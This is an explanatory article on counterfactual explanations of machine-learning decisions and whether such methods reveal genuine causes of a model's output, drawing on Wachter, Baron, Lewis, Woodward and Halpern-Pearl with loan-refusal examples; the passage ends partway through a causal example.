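# Basic causal certification: when does an explanation method reveal a genuine cause of a model's output?

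## What is a counterfactual explanation of a model's output?

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's output is a statement that the output would have been different if certain inputs had taken certain other values. For example, a bank might reject a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year and explain that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. Counterfactual explanations are now a common way to account for automated decisions about credit, hiring, parole and medical treatment. They are short and almost anyone can follow them, but a person may find one convincing even if it fails to name what caused the decision. Basic causal certification is a guarantee that an explanation method never fails in this way.

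A trained model is a function that takes a value for each of a fixed list of input variables (also called features) and returns an output. In the mortgage example in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), the model receives an applicant's income, credit score, education and age, and the bank relies heavily on its output when deciding whether to grant the loan. Developers start with a formula that has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm tunes the weights until the formula's outputs fit a large body of past cases. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone with access to the model can give it a new input, real or invented, and see the output.

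A person can have the function without understanding it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network on three facts about each of a group of law students, and it still had 941 weights. The deep networks of the time had more than ten million, while a person can hold about seven items in working memory. If a bank showed a refused applicant every weight in its model, the applicant still wouldn't understand the decision. The bank is also unlikely to do this, because companies have an interest in keeping their models secret.

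An applicant rarely needs the whole model explained. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) use a toy model that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. The model returns the beach on every hot day and on no other day, which is a fact about the whole model. On a mild day, with a friend who likes climbing, it returns the mountain, but it would have returned the cinema if the friend had preferred reading. This counterfactual explains that one output and doesn't apply to hot days, when the friend's preference makes no difference. Researchers call explanations of single outputs local and explanations of the whole model global. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation, some local and some global, and find that nearly all existing methods produce just one of the local types.

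### Finding the closest change

Verma and colleagues credit counterfactual explanations in machine learning to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who also gave the loan example with the £30,000 income. Each explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues introduced states the model's output and the values that certain variables had. It also states new values for those variables and the output the model would have returned with them if every other variable had stayed the same.

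The pattern comes from the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask whether a person would still hold a belief if the facts were different. If someone trusts a colleague only because the colleague is a Capricorn, then the star sign explains the trust, even though it is a bad reason to trust anyone. Wachter and colleagues treat a model's output the same way. The statement about the £45,000 income describes how the bank's model uses income, and it can be true even if income is a poor guide to who repays.

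Many changes to an input will usually give the other output. If £45,000 is enough for the loan, £450,000 probably is too, but the larger figure is much less informative. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the closest input that gives the output the person wanted. They write the search as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's actual input, $x'$ is a candidate replacement, $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, and $y'$ is the wanted output. The squared term measures how far the model's output on the candidate is from the wanted output, $d$ measures how far the candidate is from the actual input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term. Maximising over $\lambda$ makes the penalty for any difference from $y'$ grow without limit, so in the ideal case the chosen candidate is the one nearest to $x_i$ among those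 that give exactly $y'$.

A computer can only approximate this. Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ at one value of $\lambda$, raise $\lambda$, solve again, and stop when the result is close enough. (In a second example, on diabetes risk, they aimed for a score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they printed scored 0.51.) The search can get stuck on a candidate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The procedure is like training, except that it adjusts the data instead of the weights.

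That leaves the choice of $d$. Inputs come in different units, and there is no obvious exchange rate between a thousand pounds of income and a year of age. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each variable by that variable's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the variable ordinarily differs from person to person, and add up the results:

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\mathrm{median}_j\,\bigl|X_{j,k}-\mathrm{median}_l(X_{l,k})\bigr|$$

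The subscript $k$ runs over the input variables, and $X_{j,k}$ is the value of variable $k$ for person $j$ in the data. If five applicants have incomes of £20,000, £28,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000. The gaps from it are £10,000, £2,000, zero, £5,000 and £60,000, and the median gap is £5,000. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 therefore counts as 3 units of distance. The £90,000 income hardly affects the median gap, but it accounts for most of the standard deviation, which is about £25,000. Because the distance adds up absolute differences rather than squared ones, the search also tends to change only one or two variables, which makes the explanation shorter.

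The law school example shows how much the choice of distance function matters. The network predicted first-year marks from race, previous grade average and admission test score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, it predicted marks below the mean. Wachter and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would bring the prediction up to average. Using unscaled squared distance, they got a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. For the same student and model, the MAD-scaled distance left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the test score to 34.9. Wachter and colleagues recommend their distance only as a first choice that others can refine to suit the task.

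### What the explanations are for

Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help the person who receives it understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest the decision, and show them what to change to get a different result in future.

The third aim is the easiest to connect with the method, since the explanation says what to change. Verma and colleagues point out that this advice holds only while the lender keeps using the same model. A counterfactual can also help a person contest a decision, because it identifies particular entries in what may be a very long file. If the income entry is one of them and it is wrong, the applicant knows to dispute it. A counterfactual can also point to an objectionable basis for a decision. For both of the black students in the law school example, the closest change included a change of race, which is evidence that the network's predictions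 for them depended on race.

Understanding is the more contentious aim. Verma and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer the "why" part of a decision. Amgoud and Cooper likewise class them as answers to "why not" questions, such as why Alice did not get the loan and what would have got it for her. Wachter and colleagues expect more. They hold that a counterfactual reveals some of the dependencies between the decision and the facts fed into the model, but they do not promise that it reveals the decision's full logic.

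The three aims had a legal context. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals as something companies could offer anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since held that a customer was entitled to an explanation after an Austrian mobile operator refused her a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation had to show how the decision was made, in a form that would allow the customer to understand and challenge it. Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a description of a counterfactual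 explanation.

### Constraints on counterfactuals

Since 2017, researchers have proposed dozens of methods, which differ mainly in the conditions their counterfactuals must meet. Five conditions come up repeatedly.

- **Validity:** the changed input, when someone runs it through the model, does give the other output.
- **Proximity:** the method reports only the smallest output-changing alterations of the input.
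- **Sparsity:** the counterfactual changes few variables, even if it changes them a lot.
- **Diversity:** where a method returns several counterfactuals, they differ from one another enough to give the person a real choice.
- **Actionability:** the counterfactual leaves alone whatever the person cannot change, such as country of birth, and keeps other changes within a feasible range.

A counterfactual is valid only if it changes the output, and a search that trades one quantity against another can return some that don't. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how often this happens on four datasets about income, lending, credit risk and bail. Their own method, which explicitly rewards diversity, returned almost entirely valid counterfactuals however many they requested, up to ten per person. The other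 methods did well when one was requested but worse as the number rose. On the bail data, with ten requested, most of the next best method's results were invalid or duplicates. The more diverse counterfactuals that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan produced also lay further from the original inputs, and they note that no method can maximise both diversity and proximity.

Proximity also makes validity harder to achieve. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) observe in *counterfactuals*, their paper on the software package of that name, that an input very similar to the original tends to get a very similar output. They favour returning several counterfactuals rather than one. Several may be equally good by every measure, and a person has preferences that the method doesn't take into account, so a set is more likely to include one that suits them.

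### The refusal rule

A model small enough to check by hand makes these ideas easier to hold on to. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use one with three yes/no inputs, weighted 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which returns 1 when the weighted total reaches 0.5. Multiply everything by ten, attach some credit labels, and it becomes a rule for refusing applications. A past default counts 4 risk points, a recent move counts 1, and recent credit enquiries count 1. The lender refuses any application with 5 points or more. Three yes/no inputs allow eight different applications:

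| Past default | Recent move | Recent enquiries | Risk points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | refused |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | refused |
| yes | no | yes | 5 | refused |
| yes | no | no | 4 | approved |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | approved |
| no | yes | no | 1 | approved |
| no | no | yes | 1 | approved |
| no | no | no | 0 | approved |

The applicant is in the top row, with all three entries against them and 6 points. To find the closest approved row, one first needs a distance, and the MAD is no use here. If most applicants have the same answer to a yes/no question, the median gap is zero, and the formula would require dividing by it. Mothilal and colleagues handle inputs of this kind by counting 1 for an entry that changes and 0 for an entry that stays the same. By that count exactly one approved row lies a single change away from the applicant's, the row with no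 default and the other two entries as they were. Put in the form that Wachter and colleagues proposed, the explanation would read:

> We refused your application because your file shows a past default. If your file had shown no past default but the same recent move and recent enquiries, we would have approved your application.

Without the default, the applicant has 2 points in the table, so this counterfactual is valid. It is as close and as sparse as a counterfactual can be, because it changes only one entry. It does badly on actionability, because nobody can undo a default. But it would be very useful to an applicant who never defaulted and whose file records a default by mistake.

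## What does it take to pass basic causal certification?

Anyone can check an explanation of a model as small as the refusal rule against the table, but when the model is a large network, the applicant has to trust the method that produced the explanation. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed counterfactual methods and concluded that most don't deserve this trust because they report "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships". They classify only one of the 25 algorithms in their table as causal. The other 24 include the original search by Wachter and colleagues and the diversity-seeking method of Mothilal, Sharma and Tan.

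A spurious correlation would arise here if the refusal rule had a fourth entry, recording whether the applicant rents their home, that carried no risk points. Renters tend to move more often than owners, so more of them have a point for a recent move, and the lender refuses a larger share of them. Changing the renting entry would never change a decision, so the explanation "We refused your application because you rent" would be false. But someone who had only a list of past decisions might believe it.

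Chou and colleagues checked whether each algorithm rested on a formal theory of causation, such as the one developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and found that almost none did. They did not catch the algorithms producing spurious results, and the lack of a formal theory does not settle whether they do, since people were finding causes long before anyone had such a theory. The one algorithm marked as causal, Recourse, uses a causal model of how a person's circumstances affect each other, such as how a higher income might raise savings. How those circumstances affect each other is a separate question from which inputs cause a model's output.

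In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, the philosopher Sam Baron (2023) takes from the review the weaker claim that it remains unclear whether counterfactual methods provide causal information. Baron put the worry more strongly in a popular article, The Conversation's *Philosophers have studied counterfactuals for decades*, writing that all a bank could say with confidence was that income and credit score were correlated. The weaker claim is the one the review supports. The person who blamed renting only looked for patterns in past decisions, but counterfactual methods change an input and run the model again. Whether that is enough to find a cause depends on what a cause is, and nobody had systematically compared the methods with an account of causation.

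### Baron's argument for certification

Baron's argument has four premises.

1. One aim of explaining a model's output is to help a person understand why the model gave it.
2. A person understands why something happened only if they have a true belief about something that caused it.
3. People form such beliefs from the information that an explanation method gives them, so the method has to give them genuine causal information, meaning information that correctly picks out causes.
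4. The only way to certify that information is genuinely causal is to show that it fits a plausible account of what causation is.

If all four are true, anyone who offers explanations for the sake of understanding needs to check their method against an account of causation.

The first premise is the first of Wachter and colleagues' three aims. Baron states the second as a principle called Understanding Why: a person understands why p only if there is some q that the person correctly believes caused p. This is a necessary condition, and philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires. Some want a story that links the cause to the effect, and others want the ability to draw further conclusions. White and Garcez (2021) argue that counterfactuals explain little without a causal equation to support them. A method could therefore pass the basic test without giving people understanding.

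The principle also needs a restriction, because a mathematician can understand why there is no largest prime number even though nothing caused that. It is much more natural to look for the cause of an event, such as a model refusing a loan on a particular day.

The third premise is slightly too strong. Suppose a lender blames renting, but the applicant ignores this and correctly guesses that the default was the problem. The guess satisfies Understanding Why, which requires a true belief but not evidence for it. So people can meet the condition without genuine causal information from the method. Baron's argument still holds, because it only requires that the method deserve no credit in such cases.

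There is a larger gap between the principle and the demand for a guarantee. Understanding Why is about one person and one output, so Alice can meet the condition if her explanation names a real cause, even if the same method misleads the next applicant. Baron wants a guarantee for practical reasons. A lender could use it to choose between methods, to reassure customers and perhaps to show that it complies with the law. These reasons have some force because Alice usually can't run the model herself. She can only tell whether her explanation is correct if she knows something about the method.

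The applicant in the top row of the refusal table, who has 6 points, illustrates the fourth premise most clearly. Without the recent move, the applicant would have had 5 points and the lender would still have refused. Without both the move and the credit enquiries, the applicant would have had 4 points and the lender would have approved. One person might say the move helped to cause the refusal and another might deny it. The table contains every fact about the model but can't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what it takes to be a cause.

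Baron settles such questions with an account of causation from Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, an input is a cause if some change to it would change the output while the other inputs stay the same. Someone who rejects this account has no reason to accept a certificate based on it.

### The two guarantees

Baron defines basic causal certification as a guarantee that the information a method gives its users is always genuine causal information. Complete causal certification is a guarantee that the information is always a complete account of the causal factors behind the output. For a model $M$ and an input $x$, write $C(M,x)$ for the set of things that caused the output and $R(M,x)$ for the set of things that the method reports as causes. The definitions then come out as

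$$\text{basic: } R(M,x)\subseteq C(M,x)\qquad\qquad \text{complete: } C(M,x)\subseteq R(M,x)$$

for every model and every input that the guarantee covers.

Both guarantees are hard to meet because they must always hold, including for other models that people might use the method on. Suppose a crude method names a past default as the cause of every refusal. It is right every time for the refusal rule, because all three refused rows in the table include a default, and removing it leaves at most 2 points. But it would be wrong every time for a lender whose model didn't use defaults. The method therefore doesn't pass, even though it can give genuine causal information and often does.

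A long run of successes isn't enough to pass either. Although someone can check all eight rows of the refusal table, nobody can check every combination of income, age and debt, let alone every possible model. A pass therefore requires a general argument about how the method works, while one counterexample is enough for a fail. Certification also doesn't distinguish a method that is right 999 times in 1,000 from one that is right half the time, since both fail, though the difference would matter a great deal to a lender choosing between them.

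Basic certification resembles soundness in logic, and complete certification resembles completeness. A proof system is sound if everything it can prove is valid, and complete if it can prove everything that is valid. In both settings, one property can hold without the other. A method that lists every input as a cause will never miss an input that is a cause, but it will usually include some that aren't. A method that reports a single real cause has no false positives but may miss several other causes.

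The comparison with logic has limits. A logical system is complete if every valid statement has a proof in the system, and no single proof has to establish them all. Complete certification is much more demanding because it requires each explanation to cover all the causes of its output. Logicians also start from a precise definition of validity, whereas anyone certifying an explanation method must first defend an account of causation.

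A method that never reports anything passes the basic test under the formula above, just as a proof system that proves nothing is sound. Baron can't intend this, since the point is to give people causal information. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) summarises a basic pass as a guarantee that at least one of the variables is a genuine cause. This reading excludes methods that report nothing, but it allows methods that report non-causes alongside a genuine cause. The table below applies both readings to the applicant in the top row, who we suppose also rents.

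| Reported as causes | Is everything reported a cause? | Is at least one thing reported a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Past default | yes | yes |
| Past default, renting | no | yes |
| Renting | no | no |
| Nothing | yes | no |

Baron's definition is best read as requiring a yes in both columns. If a lender tells an applicant that the default and the renting each caused the refusal, one of those two claims is false, and a certificate that allowed it would be of little use.

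Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is really a causal problem and applies a single, stricter standard, under which an answer is "accurate and complete" only if it exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. An explanation that named one real cause but missed another would fail. Karimi also groups Baron with Chou and colleagues as critics who find both spurious correlations and incomplete explanations in counterfactual methods, though Baron concludes that these methods pass the basic test and fail only the complete one.

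The two guarantees are worth keeping apart because they serve different aims. One real cause is enough to meet the condition in Understanding Why. But someone deciding whether to contest a refusal may want to know whether the model used their race. An explanation that doesn't mention race is reassuring only if the method always reports every cause.

### Why this output and not another?

On Baron's account, a person has partial causal understanding of an output if they correctly identify at least one of its causes, and full causal understanding if they identify all of them and don't mistake anything else for a cause. Taken literally, the definition of partial understanding allows errors, so an applicant who blames both the default and the renting still has partial understanding. Basic certification protects people from such errors, provided they believe only what the method reports.

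Baron also treats causal understanding as contrastive, meaning that it always concerns what caused the model to give one output rather than another specified output on a particular run. People leave the contrast unstated when there are only two possible outputs, because it is obvious, but with three the choice of contrast can change the answer. Suppose the lender still refuses applications with 5 or more points, but now sends those with 3 or 4 points to a member of staff and approves the rest. Our applicant has 6 points.

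- **Why refused rather than approved?** Because of the default. Without it the applicant would have had 2 points. Removing the other two entries would have left 4, which isn't enough for approval.
- **Why refused rather than sent to staff?** Because of the recent move and the enquiries together. Without them the applicant would have had 4 points. Removing the default would have skipped the staff review and led straight to approval.

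Both answers are true, and they have no input in common. A method can't pass or fail until someone specifies the contrast. An applicant thinking of one contrast may also misread an answer to the other.

The causes in these answers are causes of the model's output. Baron distinguishes them from causes in the world that the model represents, and from the things an applicant can change. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not justify inferring causes in the world from causes of the model's output. That mistake is easy to make when the model predicts well. Accuracy shows that the model's predictions match what happens, and a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, but neither shows that the model produces its predictions the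 way the world produces outcomes. So a certified explanation could establish that the default entry caused the refusal, but not that past defaults cause people to miss future payments.

### Is a satisfying explanation enough?

An explanation can satisfy the person who receives it and still fail to do its job. Baron distinguishes perceived understanding, the feeling of having understood, from genuine understanding, which involves true beliefs about causes and the ability to draw accurate conclusions from them. An explanation can produce the feeling because it is familiar or offers a clear plan of action. The applicant who believes that renting was the problem may feel that they understand the refusal. If they act on that belief by giving up their tenancy and moving in with relatives, they will have another recent move on their file, and the lender will refuse them again.

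Other philosophers have worried about the same feeling. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, a survey of the debate about explainable AI (XAI), Knoks and Raleigh report that Babic and colleagues, writing about healthcare, think explanation methods can provide only "ersatz understanding", because what the methods report need not be the actual reasons for a model's output or be causally connected to it. Durán similarly warns of a "false sense of explainability".

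Some purposes don't require genuine understanding. A company that only wants fewer complaints may be content if customers feel that they understand. A more legitimate example is an applicant who wants a loan next year and needs a valid counterfactual with changes they can make. As long as the lender keeps the same model, the counterfactual will work for them whether or not anyone calls those inputs causes. Baron accepts that explanations can be good in more than one way, and claims only that genuine understanding is at least sometimes the aim.

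Trust also doesn't always require an explanation. Babic and colleagues want healthcare regulators to insist on reliable performance instead, and Knoks and Raleigh agree that a good track record should sometimes be enough. This seems right for a doctor deciding whether to act on a model's reading of a scan. A track record is less helpful to an applicant whose file wrongly records a default, because the applicant needs to know which entry to dispute, however accurate the model usually is.

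### Does the belief have to be strictly true?

The more serious objection is to the word "true" in Understanding Why. Scientists often explain things with theories and models they know are false. Knoks and Raleigh give the example of explaining a bridge collapse with Newton's physics, which is only an approximation. If false theories can provide understanding, perhaps false claims about a model can too.

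Philosophers call an explanation factive if it has to be true to count as an explanation. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that explanations of many machine-learning models can't meet this condition, because nobody can trace a particular decision through the hidden layers of a deep network and because training involves randomness. Páez would rather aim for understanding, which may not need strict truth. Some philosophers hold that only the central claims behind a person's understanding have to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that science depends on "felicitous falsehoods", idealisations that help people grasp something real.

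Much of this is compatible with Baron's principle. An engineer who uses Newton's physics, which is only approximate, can still correctly believe that a corroded cable caused a bridge to collapse, and Understanding Why requires only a true belief about the cause. If only central claims have to be true, the claim about what caused the collapse is surely one of them. Páez also acknowledges that although philosophers usually relax the truth condition for understanding a whole subject or system, relaxing it remains controversial for understanding why something happened, which is the kind of understanding Baron discusses.

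To learn that the default entry made the difference, someone only has to run the trained model again without that entry, which doesn't require looking inside the network. The difficulty of tracing a decision through the network may still prevent anyone from giving a full account of how it reached its output.

The objection has more force against methods that replace the original model with a simpler one and explain the output using that. A claim about what caused the output might be true of the simpler model but false of the original. According to Knoks and Raleigh, Fleisher compares these simpler models to the idealised models of science and sees no reason in principle to reject them for being imperfect. Knoks and Raleigh are sympathetic but point out that scientists choose what to leave out of an idealised model, so they have some idea when the omission will matter. With a deep network,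 nobody knows in advance what the simpler model has left out. This strengthens the case for certifying such methods, since a causal claim taken from the simpler model needs to be true of the original.

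## What test decides whether an input caused the output?

The obvious test of whether a past default caused a refusal is whether the lender would have refused without it. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if both happened, they are distinct, and *e* would not have happened without *c*. Lewis counted *c* as a cause of *e* if a chain of such dependences runs from *c* to *e*.

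Lewis decided what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. The lender would have approved the application without the default if it approves the application in the no-default worlds most like the actual world. In these worlds, history, including the applicant's childhood, usually runs as it did until just before the change. Then a "small miracle", a minor local breach of the laws of nature, brings the change about.

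The events must be distinct because one thing can depend on another without being caused by it. If a diamond's molecules were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard, but Baron points out that the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. Likewise, nobody can write "party" without writing "a", but writing the "a" is part of writing the word, not a cause of it. For Lewis, two events are distinct only if they are not the same event, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. By this definition, writing "a" does not cause writing "party", and the lattice does not cause the hardness if the two are not separate events.

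An entry in a loan file is clearly distinct from a model's output, since the model receives the entry as data and returns the output. So if we leave aside whether a mathematical function can cause anything, examples like the diamond don't prevent us from applying Lewis's theory to explanation methods.

### Lewis or Woodward?

Baron nevertheless prefers Woodward's account, which draws on Pearl's work. It is the most detailed theory of causation that uses counterfactuals, and philosophers and scientists use it widely. Baron's main reason is that a counterfactual can satisfy all of Lewis's restrictions and still fail to pick out a cause. According to Baron, philosophers generally agree on this, and Pearl and Woodward designed their account to avoid the known counterexamples.

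The two accounts disagree about a case in Woodward's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where an event causes an effect both directly and through many separate routes. Suppose, for example, that an applicant loses their job, that this worsens twenty other entries in their file, and that the model refuses anyone whose file shows a lost job. If those twenty entries had not worsened, the model would still have refused the application because the lost job would still be on file.

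Lewis's theory gives the wrong answer here. Keeping twenty entries healthy despite the lost job would take twenty small miracles, while keeping the applicant in work would take only one. So in the most similar world, the applicant never lost the job and the model approves. On Woodward's account, we change the twenty entries and leave the lost job alone, as happens when someone edits an input and runs the model again.

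A defender of Lewis could reply that Baron has the main problem the wrong way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents dependence between actual, distinct events as sufficient for causation but not necessary for it, and describes the missed causes as the biggest difficulty for the theory. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The shot killed the dictator, but the death doesn't depend on it, since the other assassin would have fired instead. (Lewis's chains deal with this case. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, which depends on the shot.)

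If dependence is sufficient for causation, basic certification may need no other test. A method that reports only inputs on which the output depends would then never report a false cause. It might miss causes that don't pass the test, but that is a problem only for complete certification.

A defender could also point out that causation can be defined without interventions. In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that Lewis-style counterfactuals can express a leading interventionist definition of causation without mentioning interventions. They measure how similar two situations are by comparing both the facts and the causal rules, and treat what Lewis called a small miracle as a minimal change to the rules. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) extend the same definition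 to possible worlds of the kind Lewis used.

Finally, Woodward's account looks circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the objection that manipulating something means causing it to change, so a theory that defines causes by manipulation already relies on the idea of a cause. Lewis's theory doesn't have this problem. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain causation in non-causal terms, but less so for someone certifying a method, who already knows how to overwrite an entry in a file and only wants to know whether the output would change.

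With yes/no inputs to a trained model, the two accounts will usually agree, because both involve changing an entry and running the model again. Numeric inputs are harder for Lewis's account. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved them at £45,000. The most similar world in which their income is not £30,000 may be one where they earn £30,001, and the lender still refuses. Lewis said that we should imagine the cause removed, with nothing similar in its place, but a model can't run without some number for income. Lewis's later theory, published in 2000, helps by considering a range of alterations to the cause, but it requires a way to decide which alterations are too distant to count. Woodward asks whether any possible value would change the output, and £45,000 would. For explanations of models, this seems a better reason to choose Woodward's account than the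 general failings of Lewis's theory.

### Woodward's condition

Woodward's condition defines direct causation relative to a chosen set of variables $V$. A variable $X$ is a direct cause of a variable $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ (or the probabilities of its values) while every other variable in $V$ stays fixed at some value.

An intervention on $X$ has to be surgical, meaning that it affects $Y$ only by changing $X$ and has no connection with the other causes of $Y$. Overwriting the income entry in an applicant's file is an intervention on that entry. Persuading the applicant to take a better-paid job in another city is not, because the applicant would also have to move, and the move might be the cause of any change in the output.

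Whether an input is a direct cause can depend on which variables $V$ contains, even when the network stays the same. In many neural networks, the inputs affect the output only through a layer of intermediate values. If $V$ contains just the inputs and the output, income may well be a direct cause of the refusal. If $V$ also contains the intermediate layer, income can't be a direct cause, because changing it can't affect the output while that whole layer is held fixed.

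Baron's set-up has a variable for each input and one for the output, leaving out the intermediate layer. (Baron later lets a single variable stand for several inputs, so a group of inputs can be a cause.) The output variable has only two possible values, the model's actual output and the alternative the person is asking about. Under the interventionist test, an input is a cause if changing it to some possible value, while the other inputs stay as they were, switches the output from the actual one to the alternative. The test has no proximity constraint, so the new value can be extreme. An income of £450,000 would do just as well as £45,000.

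Restricting the output to two values builds the contrast into the test, but it leaves unclear how to treat a change that produces a third value. Suppose our applicant asks why the lender's model refused them rather than sending their application to staff. Removing the default changes the output to approval, which is neither of the two values. The sensible reading is that this change doesn't count, since it doesn't produce the alternative the applicant asked about.

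Woodward's original condition requires $Y$ to change when the other variables are fixed. In *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Baumgartner finds three ways to read the word "when" in this condition. On one reading, $X$ counts as a cause whenever nobody could intervene on it. Every variable would then cause itself, because nobody can intervene on a variable without changing it. On the reading that Baumgartner thinks Woodward intended in 2003, $X$ is a cause only if the intervention is possible, the other variables can stay fixed, and $Y$ does change. In a later paper, Woodward treats a causal claim as ill-defined rather than false if the intervention is impossible.

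These differences matter little for a model whose inputs anyone can set independently, because every intervention is possible. The phrase "at some value" is a much bigger problem because it leaves unclear whether the other variables must keep their actual values.

### Causes of a particular event

Philosophers distinguish general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about particular events, such as "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer". Woodward's condition concerns general claims. An applicant who asks why the lender refused them is asking about the cause of a particular event, which Halpern and Pearl call an actual cause.

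The definition of an actual cause in Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, has three clauses. In simplified form, one or more variables having their actual values is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- AC1: the variables really had those values, and the outcome really happened.
- AC2: changing the variables would have prevented the outcome, perhaps under some special supposition about the other variables.
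- AC3: no smaller part of the proposed cause satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes unnecessary events from the cause. If dropping a lit match caused a fire, then dropping the match and sneezing would also pass AC1 and AC2, even though the sneeze did not contribute to the fire.

AC2 is the main condition, and it needs the special suppositions, which Halpern and Pearl call contingencies, to handle cases like this one. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the shattering, but without it Billy's rock, which was aimed just as well, would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Lewis's chains don't help here. Suzy's rock in mid-flight depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her rock in mid-flight, because Billy's rock is right behind it.

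A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle can't distinguish Suzy from Billy, since either throw is enough. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle while it is still intact:

$$SH = ST,\qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH,\qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

$ST$ and $BT$ stand for Suzy and Billy throwing, $SH$ and $BH$ for their rocks hitting, and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit.

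*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares the three versions of AC2, which differ in the contingencies they allow.

The original version lets us suppose that some of the other variables had values they didn't actually have. Under that supposition, a cause must meet two conditions. First, changing it must prevent the outcome. Second, if it keeps its actual value, the outcome must still happen, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. If we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the second condition. If we suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and return $BH$ to its actual value, where Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause.

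The updated version keeps both requirements but makes the check stricter. The outcome must still happen if we make only some of the hypothetical changes and leave the rest of those variables alone. It still gives the same answers for Suzy and Billy.

In the modified version, we may freeze variables only at their actual values. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so we freeze that variable and take away Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No such freezing makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether he throws or not. The extra check is no longer necessary, since freezing variables at their actual values can't change what happened.

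Halpern and Pass use a loan example to argue that freezing is more than a trick for getting Suzy and Billy right. Suppose an applicant's gender affects the decision both through their salary and through how reliable the lender thinks they are. If we freeze the perceived reliability at its actual value and change the gender, we see only the effect that goes through salary. Someone who thinks lenders should be allowed to consider salary but not stereotypes about reliability needs to separate the two effects.

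Baron's set-up has no intermediate variables to hold fixed. If the inputs don't affect each other, changing one leaves the others at their actual values. For a single input, the modified definition therefore agrees with the interventionist test as Baron applies it.

### Fixed at which values?

When Baron applies Woodward's condition, the other variables stay at their actual values. Woodward's phrase "at some value" appears to allow any values. Write $f$ for the model, $x^*$ for the actual value of the input we are testing, and $z^*$ for the actual values of all the others. The two readings are then

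$$\text{actual values: } f(x',z^*)\neq f(x^*,z^*)\ \text{ for some } x'$$

$$\text{any values: } f(x',z)\neq f(x,z)\ \text{ for some } x,\ x' \text{ and } z$$

An example that Halpern credits to Hopkins and Pearl shows how much these can differ. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots the other gun. The output is "(A and B) or C", with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1.

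The rule works equally well for a lender. Suppose a second lender refuses anyone with both a recent move (A) and recent credit enquiries (B) on file, and anyone with a past default (C). An applicant has a recent move and a past default but no recent enquiries. Which of these entries caused the refusal?

If the other entries keep their actual values, only the default caused the refusal. Without it, the applicant would have had a move but no enquiries, and the lender would have approved. Removing the move or adding enquiries would not have changed the decision, because the default would still be there.

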